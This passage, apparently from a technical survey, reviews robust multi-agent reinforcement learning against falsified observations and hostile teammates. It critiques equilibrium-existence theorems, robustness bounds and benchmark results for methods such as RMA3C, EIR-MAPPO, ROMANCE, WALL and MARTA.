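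$$V_{\pi,\chi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ \rho_t\sim\chi(\cdot\mid s_t),\ \mathbf{a}_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\rho_t)\Big],$$

and its worst-case value $\bar V_\pi(s)$ is the minimum over all admissible $\chi$. Teammates can receive different false states at the same moment, so drone A may see drone B to the north while drone C sees it to the south.

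An adversary that never changes its policy is easier to handle than one that adapts its errors to the team's policy. The fixed adversary acts like a sensor with a fixed pattern of errors, so the team faces an ordinary problem with partial observation. If the errors also map the states one-to-one, as with a compass mounted backwards, no information is lost and the agents only have to learn the new labels.

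The adversary knows the true state, and when the team's policy is fixed, it faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem with the team's reward negated. Han and colleagues use this to prove that a single adversary policy is the worst for the team from every state. The team's problem is harder because several true states can produce the same observation, and the agents must respond to it the same way in each of them.

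### A game with no best policy and no equilibrium

The problem already arises with one drone and two states. In the west state, the drone earns 1 per step for turning west and 0 for turning east. In the east state, the rewards are reversed. The state never changes, and the adversary can show the drone the observation from either state, whichever one it is in.

Let $p$ be the probability that the drone turns west when it sees the west picture, and $q$ the probability that it turns west when it sees the east picture. In the west state, the adversary shows whichever picture makes the drone less likely to turn west, so the drone earns $\min(p,q)$ per step. In the east state, it earns $1-\max(p,q)$.

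| Policy | West, true picture | East, true picture | West, worst picture | East, worst picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the sensor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always turn west | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always turn east | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy that is best in every state would have to earn 1 in both of the last two columns. The two worst-case rewards cannot add up to more than 1, so no such policy exists.

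The example has no robust Nash equilibrium either. Han and colleagues require that, from every true state, neither an agent nor its adversary can do better by changing only its own policy. In the west state, a drone that always turns west earns 1 against any adversary. An equilibrium policy must therefore also earn 1 there, even when the adversary shows the drone the most damaging picture, so it must turn west whatever the drone sees. By the same argument for the east state, it must turn east whatever the drone sees, and no policy can do both. Adding teammates whose actions have no effect extends the example to teams of any size.

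Han and colleagues use games in which two agents earn 1 for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. Their first game correctly shows that no policy is best from both states. With $\gamma=0.99$, a pair that always chooses different actions has worst-case values of 0 and 100, while a pair that tosses coins has 50 and 50. Their second game is meant to have no Nash equilibrium, but it has one. If both agents toss coins, they match half the time whatever either of them changes alone and whatever the adversaries show, so the coin-tossing pair is an equilibrium under their definition. Their theorem is still true, because the one-drone game proves it.

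Memory does not help the drone in this game, because an adversary that always shows the west picture produces the same history in both states. Han and colleagues restrict their theory to policies without memory, partly to keep computation manageable. Memory should help more in a realistic task, since a drone that was at the northern site a second ago cannot be at the southern one now.

### Maximising the average worst case

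Han and colleagues replace the demand for optimality in every state with a single number. Their robust agent policy maximises

$$\sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,\bar V_\pi(s_0),$$

the worst-case value averaged over the states in which a mission may start. Such a policy always exists when the states and actions are finite. A policy is then a finite list of probabilities, and the set of all such lists is closed and bounded. The average worst-case value changes continuously as the probabilities change, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum somewhere. The proof never has to reconcile the demands of different states, because the starting probabilities settle every conflict between them.

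The guarantee covers the average over starting states, so it sets no useful floor for a mission that begins in an unlikely one. If the drone starts in the west state 70% of the time, the robust agent policy always turns west. It earns an average of 0.7 per step in the worst case, but nothing whenever the mission starts in the east. Choosing the direction by coin toss guarantees an average of only 0.5 per step, but does so from either start. A designer who loses an aircraft each time the reward is zero may well prefer the coin toss.

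The objective also needs a shared reward. With separate rewards, the adversaries have separate aims and play a game among themselves that may have no single worst outcome. Zhou and Liu (2022, *RoMFAC*) study a closely related game in which some agents may not be under attack, and they also find that a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

### He and colleagues' existence theorem

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, keep the equilibrium. They argue that a maximin solution suits a team with one reward but cannot describe agents with different interests. In their model each adversary takes an action $b$, and a perturbation function $f$ turns the true state and that action into the false state $f(s,b)$. They state that a robust equilibrium exists under five conditions:

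- All rewards are bounded.
- The sets of states, agents' actions and adversaries' actions are finite.
- The transition and reward functions stay the same over time.
- For each true state, $f$ matches the adversary's actions one-to-one with false states.
- All agents share one reward function.

The finiteness condition excludes continuous positions and motor commands unless the designer rounds them to a grid. The third condition excludes a battery that weakens during the mission unless the state includes the battery's charge. The shared reward excludes opponents and other agents with different interests, who were the reason for choosing an equilibrium.

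The one-to-one condition is harder to interpret. As written, it excludes little, because it only stops two of the adversary's actions from producing the same false state, and a designer could delete the duplicate action. Han and colleagues describe the condition more strictly, as requiring the adversary's policy to map states one-to-one. That would exclude the most damaging kind of error, in which different true states produce the same observation. For example, a frozen GPS receiver reports the same position wherever the drone flies.

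The one-drone game casts doubt on the theorem as stated. It satisfies all five conditions, with "show west" and "show east" as the adversary's two actions, but has no equilibrium that holds from both states. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) calls the result a proof of conditional existence and describes its main step as a conversion into a finite two-person zero-sum game. In that game, the adversaries' options depend on the true state. A likely explanation is that the proof finds a solution for each state separately, and that these solutions can require different responses to the same observation. Han and colleagues identify this conflict and consider the Nash equilibrium a poor solution concept for false observations. All six people who wrote the existence proof also co-wrote that paper.

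He et al. also propose a Q-learning rule that they say converges to the equilibrium, but this claim is in doubt because the equilibrium may not exist. Their actor-critic version can be useful without such a guarantee, and they report that it beat several other methods in simulated tasks with false states. They also report that policies with a memory of recent observations did better than those without.

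### What a smooth policy guarantees

A maximum that exists may still be low. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, bound how much reward a false observation can cost a given policy. They call a policy $L$-smooth if

$$\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s')\rVert_1\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert,$$

which means that the action probabilities change by at most $L$ in total for each unit of distance between two states. Suppose every observation is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and every reward lies between −1 and 1. Then the loss in expected return is at most

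$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1-\gamma$ comes from bounding the loss at a single step, and the other from summing the losses over all steps. At any one step, the error changes the action probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$ in total, and action values are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude, so the resulting loss is at most $L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Errors occur at every step, and summing the discounted losses divides by $1-\gamma$ again. This argument gives a bound half as large as the published one. Neither bound requires the environment to be smooth, and both hold for adversarial as well as random errors.

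The bound says something only if it is smaller than the largest loss that could happen anyway. Returns lie between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$. The published bound is below this figure exactly when

$$L\varepsilon<1-\gamma.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it allows a loss of 2,000, although the largest possible loss is 200.

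As with the bound for changed dynamics, part of the excess comes from counting the same failure more than once. A tighter bound follows from comparing two runs of the same mission, one with true and one with false observations. The runs stay identical until the first step at which the actions differ, which at each step happens with probability at most $L\varepsilon/2$. After that the difference in return is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, suitably discounted. The expected loss is then at most

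$$\frac{L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma L\varepsilon/2)}.$$

| $L\varepsilon$ | Published bound | Bound from the first difference | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 168 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 67 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 9.5 | 200 |

The tighter bound never exceeds the largest possible loss, but at $L\varepsilon=0.1$ it is still 84% of that loss. A reassuringly low bound requires a very smooth policy. For position errors of half a metre, $L\varepsilon=0.01$ means $L=0.02$ per metre. A policy that always steers left in one place and always steers right in another must change its action probabilities by 2 in total, so the two places must be at least 100 metres apart. A drone that has to pass a tree on one side or the other cannot use a policy that changes so gradually.

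Bukharin and colleagues extend the result to teams by treating the joint action as one action. The joint policy then has to be smooth. If three drones each have a false reading, the joint action probabilities can change three times as much as they would for one drone. Each drone's policy must therefore be three times as smooth to keep the same bound.

A policy that loses little to false observations can still perform badly. The drone that always turns west has $L=0$ and loses nothing to false observations because it ignores them. Bukharin and colleagues' second theorem addresses this by showing that smooth, nearly optimal policies exist in smooth environments, and they base a training penalty called ERNIE on both theorems. They define a smooth environment as one where nearby states have overlapping distributions over next states. Noise-free physics does not meet this definition, because two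 slightly different positions normally lead to different next positions, so the distributions do not overlap.

Zhou and Liu prove a similar bound for the loss that an attack on one more agent can cause. It multiplies the largest change in the team's action probabilities, measured by total variation, by

$$2\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\max|R|,$$

where $R$ is the agent's reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 in size, the factor is 19,802. The bound falls below the maximum loss of 200 only if the attack shifts less than about one percentage point of probability. Both theorems support the idea that a team should act alike on true and false pictures, but neither certifies a useful return at the error sizes and mission lengths that drones would face.

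### How RMA3C trains a team and its adversaries

Han and colleagues search for the robust agent policy with RMA3C (robust multi-agent adversarial actor-critic). Each agent has an actor network and an adversary network, and training uses a critic that takes the true state and the joint action as input.

At every step, adversary $i$ receives the true state and outputs a shift, which the program clips so that no coordinate moves by more than the budget $d$. The actor chooses an action from the shifted state, with some exploration noise. The program stores the true state, the joint action, the reward and the next true state.

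The critic learns from these records as in MADDPG, except in how it estimates the value of the next state. Lagging copies of the adversaries first falsify that state, and lagging copies of the actors then choose their actions from the false versions. The critic therefore learns the value of true states for a team that will keep receiving false versions of them.

The actors and adversaries then move in opposite directions. If $\theta_i$ and $w_i$ are the weights of agent $i$'s actor and adversary,

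$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta_\pi\nabla_{\theta_i}Q(s,\mathbf{a}),\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta_\chi\nabla_{w_i}Q(s,\mathbf{a}),$$

where the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ comes from the actors' replies to the adversaries' pictures. The adversary's weights affect the critic's estimate only by changing what the agent sees and therefore what it does, which matches the structure of the game.

This kind of simultaneous update circles away from the equilibrium in the game $xy$, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that it need not converge. They set the learning rate to 0.01 for the actors and 0.001 for the adversaries. An adversary that learns this slowly may lag behind the policy it is attacking, and the team would then train against an attack weaker than the worst case.

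### RMA3C's scores in cooperative navigation

The main cooperative test is cooperative navigation with three agents. Han and colleagues compared RMA3C with MADDPG, M3DDPG and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is a common policy-gradient method. They averaged the scores over 2,000 episodes and ten runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | No disturbance | Random noise | Learned adversary |
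|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −388.59 | −487.67 | −537.56 |
| M3DDPG | −390.94 | −478.96 | −515.85 |
| MAPPO | −381.70 | −523.83 | −572.39 |
| RMA3C | not reported | −390.20 | −400.82 |

MADDPG's score drops by 149 points between the first column and the last, and M3DDPG's by 125. M3DDPG's training against teammates' worst actions therefore gave little protection against false observations. RMA3C's lead of 115 points over M3DDPG is larger than the spread that Han and colleagues report for either score (63 and 75). The learned adversary also lowered the scores of all four methods more than random noise did.

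RMA3C's lead shrank in a larger team. With six agents facing learned adversaries, it scored −3,079 and MAPPO scored −3,122, a difference of 1.4%. MADDPG and M3DDPG trailed by roughly 10%.

Neither the main tables nor the appendix gives RMA3C's score without a disturbance, so the experiment does not show how much the protection lowers the score when observations are true. The nearest substitute is its score of −390.20 under random noise, which is about what MADDPG and M3DDPG score without a disturbance. This suggests a small loss in this task if the policy does at least as well on true observations as on noisy ones, which is likely but not certain for a team that always trained with false ones. In a second cooperative task, where each of two agents knows only the other's target, RMA3C scored −46.23 under noise. Without a disturbance, MADDPG scored −45.79 and MAPPO scored −37.62, so the loss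 relative to the best available method could be larger.

For the learned adversary in the last column, Han and colleagues saved the adversary networks at the end of RMA3C's training and used them to disturb the other methods in both training and testing. RMA3C was therefore tested against adversaries it had already met in training. The other methods faced adversaries that had learned to exploit a different policy, so adversaries trained against them might have hurt them more. These two effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

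The RMA3C team scored −400.82 against one adversary it had already faced in training. Its true worst-case score may be lower, because no one has yet trained a new adversary against the finished team.

Other researchers compute the test attack against the finished policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains teams to find routes through a grid, computes its attacks on a frozen baseline network during training but on the defending network during evaluation. Its simplest attack takes one gradient step at the full budget. This attack is tailored to the policy but optimized only for the current time step, like the greedy attacks in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

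Zhou and Liu also test the finished networks with and without an attack. In their simulated battle between two groups of 64 agents, the attack uses ten gradient steps to search for the picture that changes an agent's action the most. An ordinary team won 66% of its battles with no attack, 48% with 8 of its agents under attack, and none with 32 under attack. The team with robust training won all its battles with no attack and 90% with all 64 agents under attack. Robust training therefore did not visibly reduce nominal performance, though the gain depended heavily on the training schedule. A version that increased the robustness penalty once, rather than three times in succession, won only 52% of its battles with no attack.

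### Small aircraft with corrupted positions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, March 2026) applies worst-case training to delivery drones that must keep apart in busy airspace. Each aircraft broadcasts its own GPS position, so a GPS fault can corrupt an aircraft's information about both itself and its neighbours.

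The simulation has two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross once and later merge. Each aircraft follows its route at a cruising speed of 20 metres per second, and once a second it slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. It observes up to five neighbours within 500 metres. If two aircraft come within 100 metres of each other, the simulation counts it as a near mid-air collision.

At each step, every aircraft receives the true observation with probability $1-R$ and a perturbed one with probability $R$. The perturbation may shift each position by up to 60 metres along each axis, each speed by up to 2 metres per second and each heading by up to 5 degrees. Zongo and colleagues took the position limit from errors measured among tall buildings. The reward always depends on the true positions, because these determine whether aircraft collide.

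Most adversarial training searches for the worst picture by repeated steps or trains a second network to find it. Zongo and colleagues use a formula instead. If $S$ is the table of true positions, speeds and other quantities, $\kappa$ the table of limits and $V$ the critic's estimate, the false picture is

$$\Xi=S-\kappa\odot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big).$$

The formula changes every number in the table by the full amount allowed, in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. For example, if the estimate rises when a neighbour is further east, the formula shifts that neighbour's observed position 60 metres west. This requires one gradient calculation and no search.

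The formula gives the critic's exact minimum when the critic is a straight line across the allowed range. If its slope changes gradually, the error grows with the square of the limits, so it is negligible for small shifts. The shifts here are not small, since two aircraft that each appear 60 metres out of place can seem 120 metres closer along one axis, more than the distance that defines a near mid-air collision. The critic network also has kinks where its slope jumps, and Zongo and colleagues give a weaker error bound for that case.

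This adversary differs more fundamentally from the one in Han and colleagues' game. The formula selects the observation that the critic would rate lowest if it were true, but the most harmful observation is the one that provokes the worst action in the real situation. The formula can therefore choose an observation full of close neighbours, which may only make the aircraft cautious, over one that shows a nearby aircraft at a safe distance, which may cause a collision.

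The aircraft first learn a shared policy from true observations with PPO, and the researchers freeze a copy of it. They then train a second policy, the robust one, with corruption rates between 0 and 50%. The frozen critic generates all the false observations, so the adversary cannot adapt to the new policy. This avoids the instability of two learners adapting to each other, but the policy can learn the patterns of a fixed adversary, which is why Pinto and colleagues rejected using one.

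The second phase uses two penalties. An invariance penalty discourages the policy from acting differently on true and corrupted observations, and an anchoring penalty keeps it close to the frozen policy on true ones. The policy did best with both. With the invariance penalty alone, near-collisions were frequent even without corruption. When only the anchoring penalty was used, the policy worked at low corruption rates but deteriorated sharply above about 50%.

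Zongo and colleagues compared the robust policy with the policy from the first phase over 100 episodes at each corruption rate.

| Corruption rate | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | comparable safety | comparable safety |
| Up to about 25% | near zero near-collisions | near zero near-collisions |
| Up to about 35% | rising steeply above 25% | near zero near-collisions |
| 95% | about 18 per episode | about 5 per episode |

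Robust training raised the level of corruption at which near-collisions begin from about 25% to about 35%, and made the deterioration beyond that point more gradual. It did not visibly reduce safety when the observations were correct. Even the ordinary policy tolerated about 25% corruption. An aircraft that receives a false observation one second usually receives a correct one the next, and at 20 metres per second it often has time to correct a mistake.

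The theory behind the invariance penalty does not explain these results. If the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's replies to true and false pictures is at most $B$, Zongo and colleagues bound the expected loss by

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B},$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of an action's value. Two returns can never differ by more than $2Q_{\max}$. With their $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $R=0.35$, the bound is below that figure only if $B$ is less than about 0.0017, so it has the same weakness as the smoothness bound. The paper does not report the value of $B$ that training reached.

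Zongo and colleagues compare their policy only with one that never trained on corrupted data. They point out that their results do not show whether the formula works better than repeated gradient attacks, or even than random noise added during training. They also did not train a new adversary against the finished policy, and they left out delayed and lost broadcasts.

The simulation differs most from a real attack in its timing. It corrupts each second's observation at random, independently of the others, so at a rate of 35% an aircraft receives five false observations in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Real attackers can match the authentic GPS signal and then shift the reported position slowly enough for the motion to look plausible. Field tests of such spoofing succeeded between 5% and 40% of the time. This range is similar to the tested corruption rates, but the two are not comparable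 because a successful attack can falsify every reading that follows. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

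## Simulation experiments that train a team against adversarial members

M3DDPG protects a drone against small shifts in its teammates' actions, but a teammate with a jammed motor or a hijacked controller could take any action. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine failure, in which the failed member keeps acting and the others don't know which member it is.

### Too many possible traitors

If each of $N$ agents is either sound or hostile, $2^N-1$ combinations include at least one hostile agent. A team therefore has 7 cases to prepare for with three drones, 1,023 with ten and 1,048,575 with twenty. Intermittent faults create even more cases. If faults occur at 8 steps of a 60-step mission, and each fault hits one of five agents, there are about $10^{15}$ possible sequences.

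M3DDPG avoids the count by having each agent prepare for a single case, in which all the others are hostile. A hypothetical example shows how much reward this approach can lose without M3DDPG's limit on how far the others' actions can shift. Two drones make ten trips to clear a site. On each trip, a drone can either help its partner carry a crate, which earns 10 with a sound partner and 0 with a hostile one, or carry small loads alone, which always earns 4.

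| Plan | Sound partner | Hostile partner | Average if 10% of partners are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always work together | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Work together until the partner fails, then alone | 100 | 36 | 93.6 |

Strict minimax picks the first plan and gives up 60 points whenever the partner is sound. The third plan gives up at most 4 points, because the drone finds out what kind of partner it has. Researchers have tried several ways of training neural networks to behave this way. Most simulate a limited selection of the hostile cases. Mutual-information regularisation, covered in the next section, is meant as a substitute that takes less computation.

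### Inferring who is hostile

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, a different group from the one behind M3DDPG, train agents to estimate who is hostile while the mission is running. At the start of each episode, chance gives every agent a type, 0 for cooperative or 1 for hostile. The types stay fixed until the episode ends, and an adversary chooses the actions of the hostile agents. Each agent sees only its own history $H$, from which it forms a belief $p(\theta\mid H)$ about the list of types $\theta$. The team's policy should then solve

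$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy and $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return under types $\theta$. The minimum covers what a hostile agent might do, and the average covers who it might be.

The solution is called an *ex interim* robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium. "Ex interim" means that the agents judge their options partway through the mission, using the evidence so far. The *ex ante* version keeps using the probabilities from before the mission. In the crate example, a drone that never updates its probabilities can do no better than always working together, while updating makes the third plan available.

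Li and colleagues extend the Kakutani argument of Kardeş and colleagues to prove that both equilibria exist when there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, though the agents may have to randomise. Li and colleagues also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst adversary. The proof assumes that the history eventually reveals everyone's type. That assumption is doubtful when an adversary copies a sound agent perfectly until a critical moment, and a short mission may end before the history reveals the types.

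EIR-MAPPO adds a belief network and a learning adversary to MAPPO. The belief network learns from examples labelled with the agents' true types, which are available in simulation, and the policy receives the network's estimate as an extra input. The adversary learns faster than the team, so that the team always faces something close to a best reply. In RMA3C, by contrast, the adversaries learned ten times more slowly than the actors.

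Training converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 under a list of conditions:

- The team's learning rate must become negligible relative to the adversary's.
- The critic's estimates must change smoothly with its inputs.
- Training must visit every combination of state, action and type infinitely often.
- A globally stable equilibrium must exist for every list of types.

The last condition assumes away much of the difficulty, since learners cycle in the game $xy$ because its equilibrium does not attract them. Li and colleagues say that a global guarantee from finite data without such restrictive assumptions remains an open problem.

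#### A fresh adversary for every frozen team

The experiments used three tasks. The first was the two-state matching game from Han and colleagues. The second was level-based foraging, where agents on a grid can collect an item only if enough of them stand next to it. The third came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on the team and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. In the battle used here, the team's four marines fought three enemy marines.

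After training each team, Li and colleagues froze it and trained a new adversary to control one member for whole episodes. They repeated this for every member with five random seeds, giving 20 attacks per method in the two larger tasks. This is the toughest test in this section and the same kind that Littman used in 1994.

Under attack, EIR-MAPPO's return came close to the maximum achievable with one hostile member, which is 50 in the matching game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. It did about as well as a version told each member's true type. In these tasks, it also scored about as well as ordinary MAPPO when no member was hostile.

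Recordings of the battles show how the other methods failed. Under MADDPG and M3DDPG, two marines followed a hostile teammate that walked downwards, leaving one marine to face three enemies. Marines trained with a version of EIR-MAPPO without beliefs sometimes retreated correctly but split their fire between two enemies. In one battle, the hostile marine advanced, two damaged teammates fell back as if help were coming, and the enemy killed a third teammate.

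Li and colleagues also tested EIR-MAPPO against disturbances it had not trained on: a teammate acting at random, adversarial noise in one agent's observations at three strengths, and adversaries trained against a different algorithm's team. Averaged over all the attacks, EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines by 5.8% in the matching game, 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft. The actor-critic method of He and colleagues, which trains on false observations, withstood false observations but failed against hostile actions. Li and colleagues argue that a false observation does harm only through the action it provokes, so training against bad actions also protects against false observations. The argument is plausible for a single deceived agent, but it applies less clearly to an error that deceives the whole team at once, because EIR-MAPPO trained with at most one unreliable member.

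Limiting each episode to one hostile agent reduces the number of possible sets of adversaries from $2^N-1$ to $N$. Li and colleagues call several adversaries a straightforward extension. This is true of the definitions, but the belief network may be harder to extend, because with ten agents and any number of adversaries it would have to distinguish 1,024 possibilities instead of 11, counting the case with no adversary.

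### Breeding varied attackers

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, instead limit the number of hostile actions. Their attacker can override at most $K$ actions per episode, one agent at a time, and can choose a different victim each time. It forces the victim to take the action that the victim's own network rates lowest, so it only has to learn which agent to attack and when.

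A budget of this kind links the steps of a mission, because an attack used now is not available later. This breaks the rectangularity that backward calculation depends on. Yuan and colleagues restore it by adding the number of remaining attacks to the state. The team then faces an ordinary cooperative problem against any one fixed attacker, which the researchers solve with QMIX.

A team that trains against a single attacker tends to learn that attacker's habits. The method, called ROMANCE, therefore keeps an archive of attackers and updates it as follows:

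1. It picks several attackers from the archive, favouring those that currently do the most damage.
2. It trains them further against the team, with a bonus for choosing victims and moments differently from one another and a penalty that discourages them from spending the whole budget at the start.
3. It adds each new attacker if its behaviour differs enough from the most similar one in the archive. Otherwise it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, the oldest attacker goes.
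4. It trains the team against the selected attackers, then repeats the cycle.

The benchmark was six StarCraft maps with 3 to 10 units per side, and $K$ was between 4 and 8. The table shows win rates averaged over the maps. "Single adversary" is Pinto and colleagues' scheme and "population" is Vinitsky and colleagues', both adapted to teams.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers |
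|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| Single adversary | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Population | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Training against a single adversary was the only method that markedly lowered the win rate without attacks. ROMANCE did not lower it on average, though on the eight-marine map it won 94% of its battles and ordinary QMIX won 98%. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of attacks on only one map. ROMANCE had trained there with 8 attacks and won 82% of its battles at that number. Its win rate fell gradually, to 67% with 10 attacks and 42%, about half the original rate, with 14. Ordinary QMIX won 27%, 12% and 3% at the same three attack levels.

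The test attackers were new to all the teams and came from additional runs of ROMANCE's own generator. This guards against memorising particular attackers but not against learning the generator's style. Every test attacker also followed the same rule, making one victim at a time take its lowest-rated action. Yuan and colleagues ran five seeds and did not report training a new adversary against the finished team.

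### Wolfpack: attacking the helpers

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) soon exposed this weakness with a different attack. The paper observes that a robust team survives a single bad action because other agents help. Its attack therefore overrides one agent for one step, then overrides the likely helpers for the next three. To find the helpers, it computes how much the shared value estimate would push each agent to change its behaviour after the first hit, and picks the agents with the largest changes. A network that predicts the next few steps picks the moments when the attack should do the most damage.

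The defence, WALL, is ordinary team training in episodes that contain these attacks. Lee and colleagues tested it on the same six maps with five seeds, against attackers from separately seeded runs.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| Single adversary | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
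| Population | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

ROMANCE dropped from 87.5% against its own kind of attacker to 59.1% against Wolfpack, and from 90.9% to 28.6% on the eight-marine map. Training on random attacks, which needs no learned adversary, did slightly better than ROMANCE against Wolfpack. This also held when VDN replaced QMIX as the base algorithm, but with QPLEX, ROMANCE did better on most maps. Much of ROMANCE's advantage therefore seems to be specific to the attacks it trained on.

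WALL also beat ROMANCE against the evolved attackers, which WALL had not trained on. This is better evidence for WALL than its score against Wolfpack, the attack WALL was built to resist.

The comparison may make Wolfpack look stronger than it is. Lee and colleagues gave all attacks the same number of attacked steps, 4 or 8 depending on the map, but Wolfpack can override several agents in one step. On the largest map it can change up to 26 individual actions per episode, against 8 for the evolved attackers. On the two maps with three agents, both attacks can change the same number of actions, and the results are mixed. Wolfpack cut ordinary QMIX to 31.0% on one of these maps, where the evolved attackers left it at 66.5%. On the other, QMIX scored 84.4% under Wolfpack and 72.4% under the evolved attackers.

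The evolved attackers also hurt ordinary QMIX far less in Lee and colleagues' test than in Yuan and colleagues' original experiments. On one map with 8 attacks, QMIX won 54% of its battles in Lee and colleagues' test and 27% in the original. Either the attackers were weaker or the ordinary team was better trained, so win rates under evolved attackers evidently can't be compared directly between papers.

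Win rates in undisturbed battles are also a coarse measure. Nearly every method wins more than 90% of these battles, which leaves little room for differences to appear, and a win with one survivor counts as much as a win with eight, even though a drone operator would want to know the losses.

The most damaging attacks did not train the most robust teams. On the eight-marine map, attacking three helpers produced the most robust team. The team learned too little from attacks on one helper, and its learning deteriorated with attacks on four. Learning also deteriorated when Pinto and colleagues gave their adversary too much force. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the first victim at random trained better teams than choosing the most damaging victim, because the attacks were more varied. WALL is therefore not minimax training in the strict sense, and neither is ROMANCE.

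### Inducing faults only where they hurt

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, study faults rather than enemies. They argue that an adversary active at every step makes a team too cautious, while real faults are rare and matter much more in some places than in others. Their method, MARTA, adds two learners to training. The Switcher decides at each step whether a fault happens and which agent has it, and the Adversary then controls that agent. The faulty behaviour may be random or deliberately harmful.

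The Switcher is trained to lower the team's reward but incurs a penalty $c$ for every fault, so it should cause a fault only where this lowers the team's expected return by more than $c$. Suppose a fault lowers the expected return from 10 to 9.5 on an open road and from 10 to 4 at a crossroads. With a penalty of 1, the Switcher should cause faults only at the crossroads. In the traffic task, the trained Switcher similarly concentrated its faults at junctions, entrances and exits. As the penalty approaches zero, MARTA becomes training against a constant adversary. A variant replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of faults and, like ROMANCE, adds the remaining number to the state.

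#### The minimax value

Mguni and colleagues state that the game between the team and the Switcher has a unique minimax value,

$$v^*(s)=\min_{g}\max_{\pi}v(s\mid\pi,g)=\max_{\pi}\min_{g}v(s\mid\pi,g),$$

where $g$ is the Switcher's policy and $v$ the team's expected return. The order of commitment would then make no difference. The proof repeats a backward step that takes the smaller of two numbers: the value of carrying on normally, and $c$ plus the value after the worst fault. As in the proof by Kardeş and colleagues, the repetitions converge to one answer. A version of Q-learning converges too, with a table of values or with estimates that are linear in fixed features. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees do not extend to deep networks.

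Even in the tabular case, the computed value is not a lower bound on the team's reward. The backward step adds $c$, the Switcher's penalty, whenever a fault occurs, but a real motor failure carries no such penalty.

The formula also gives the healthy agents an advantage, because they choose after the faulty agent's action is known. Suppose two drones receive a reward of 1 if they pick the same one of two channels and 0 otherwise. Under the formula, a fault does no harm because the healthy drone can match the faulty one. If they choose simultaneously, a hostile partner can limit the healthy drone to an average reward of 0.5. The claim that the order of commitment doesn't change the value therefore needs more support than the backward step provides.

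#### The gains under faults

The experiments added MARTA to QMIX and VDN in a traffic grid, foraging, a chase called SimpleTag and three StarCraft battles. The table gives the final return under faults, with the standard deviation over three seeds. QMIX and VDN had different fault settings in most tasks, so only neighbouring columns are comparable.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
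|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Foraging | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| SimpleTag | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 347 ± 19 | 420 ± 6 |
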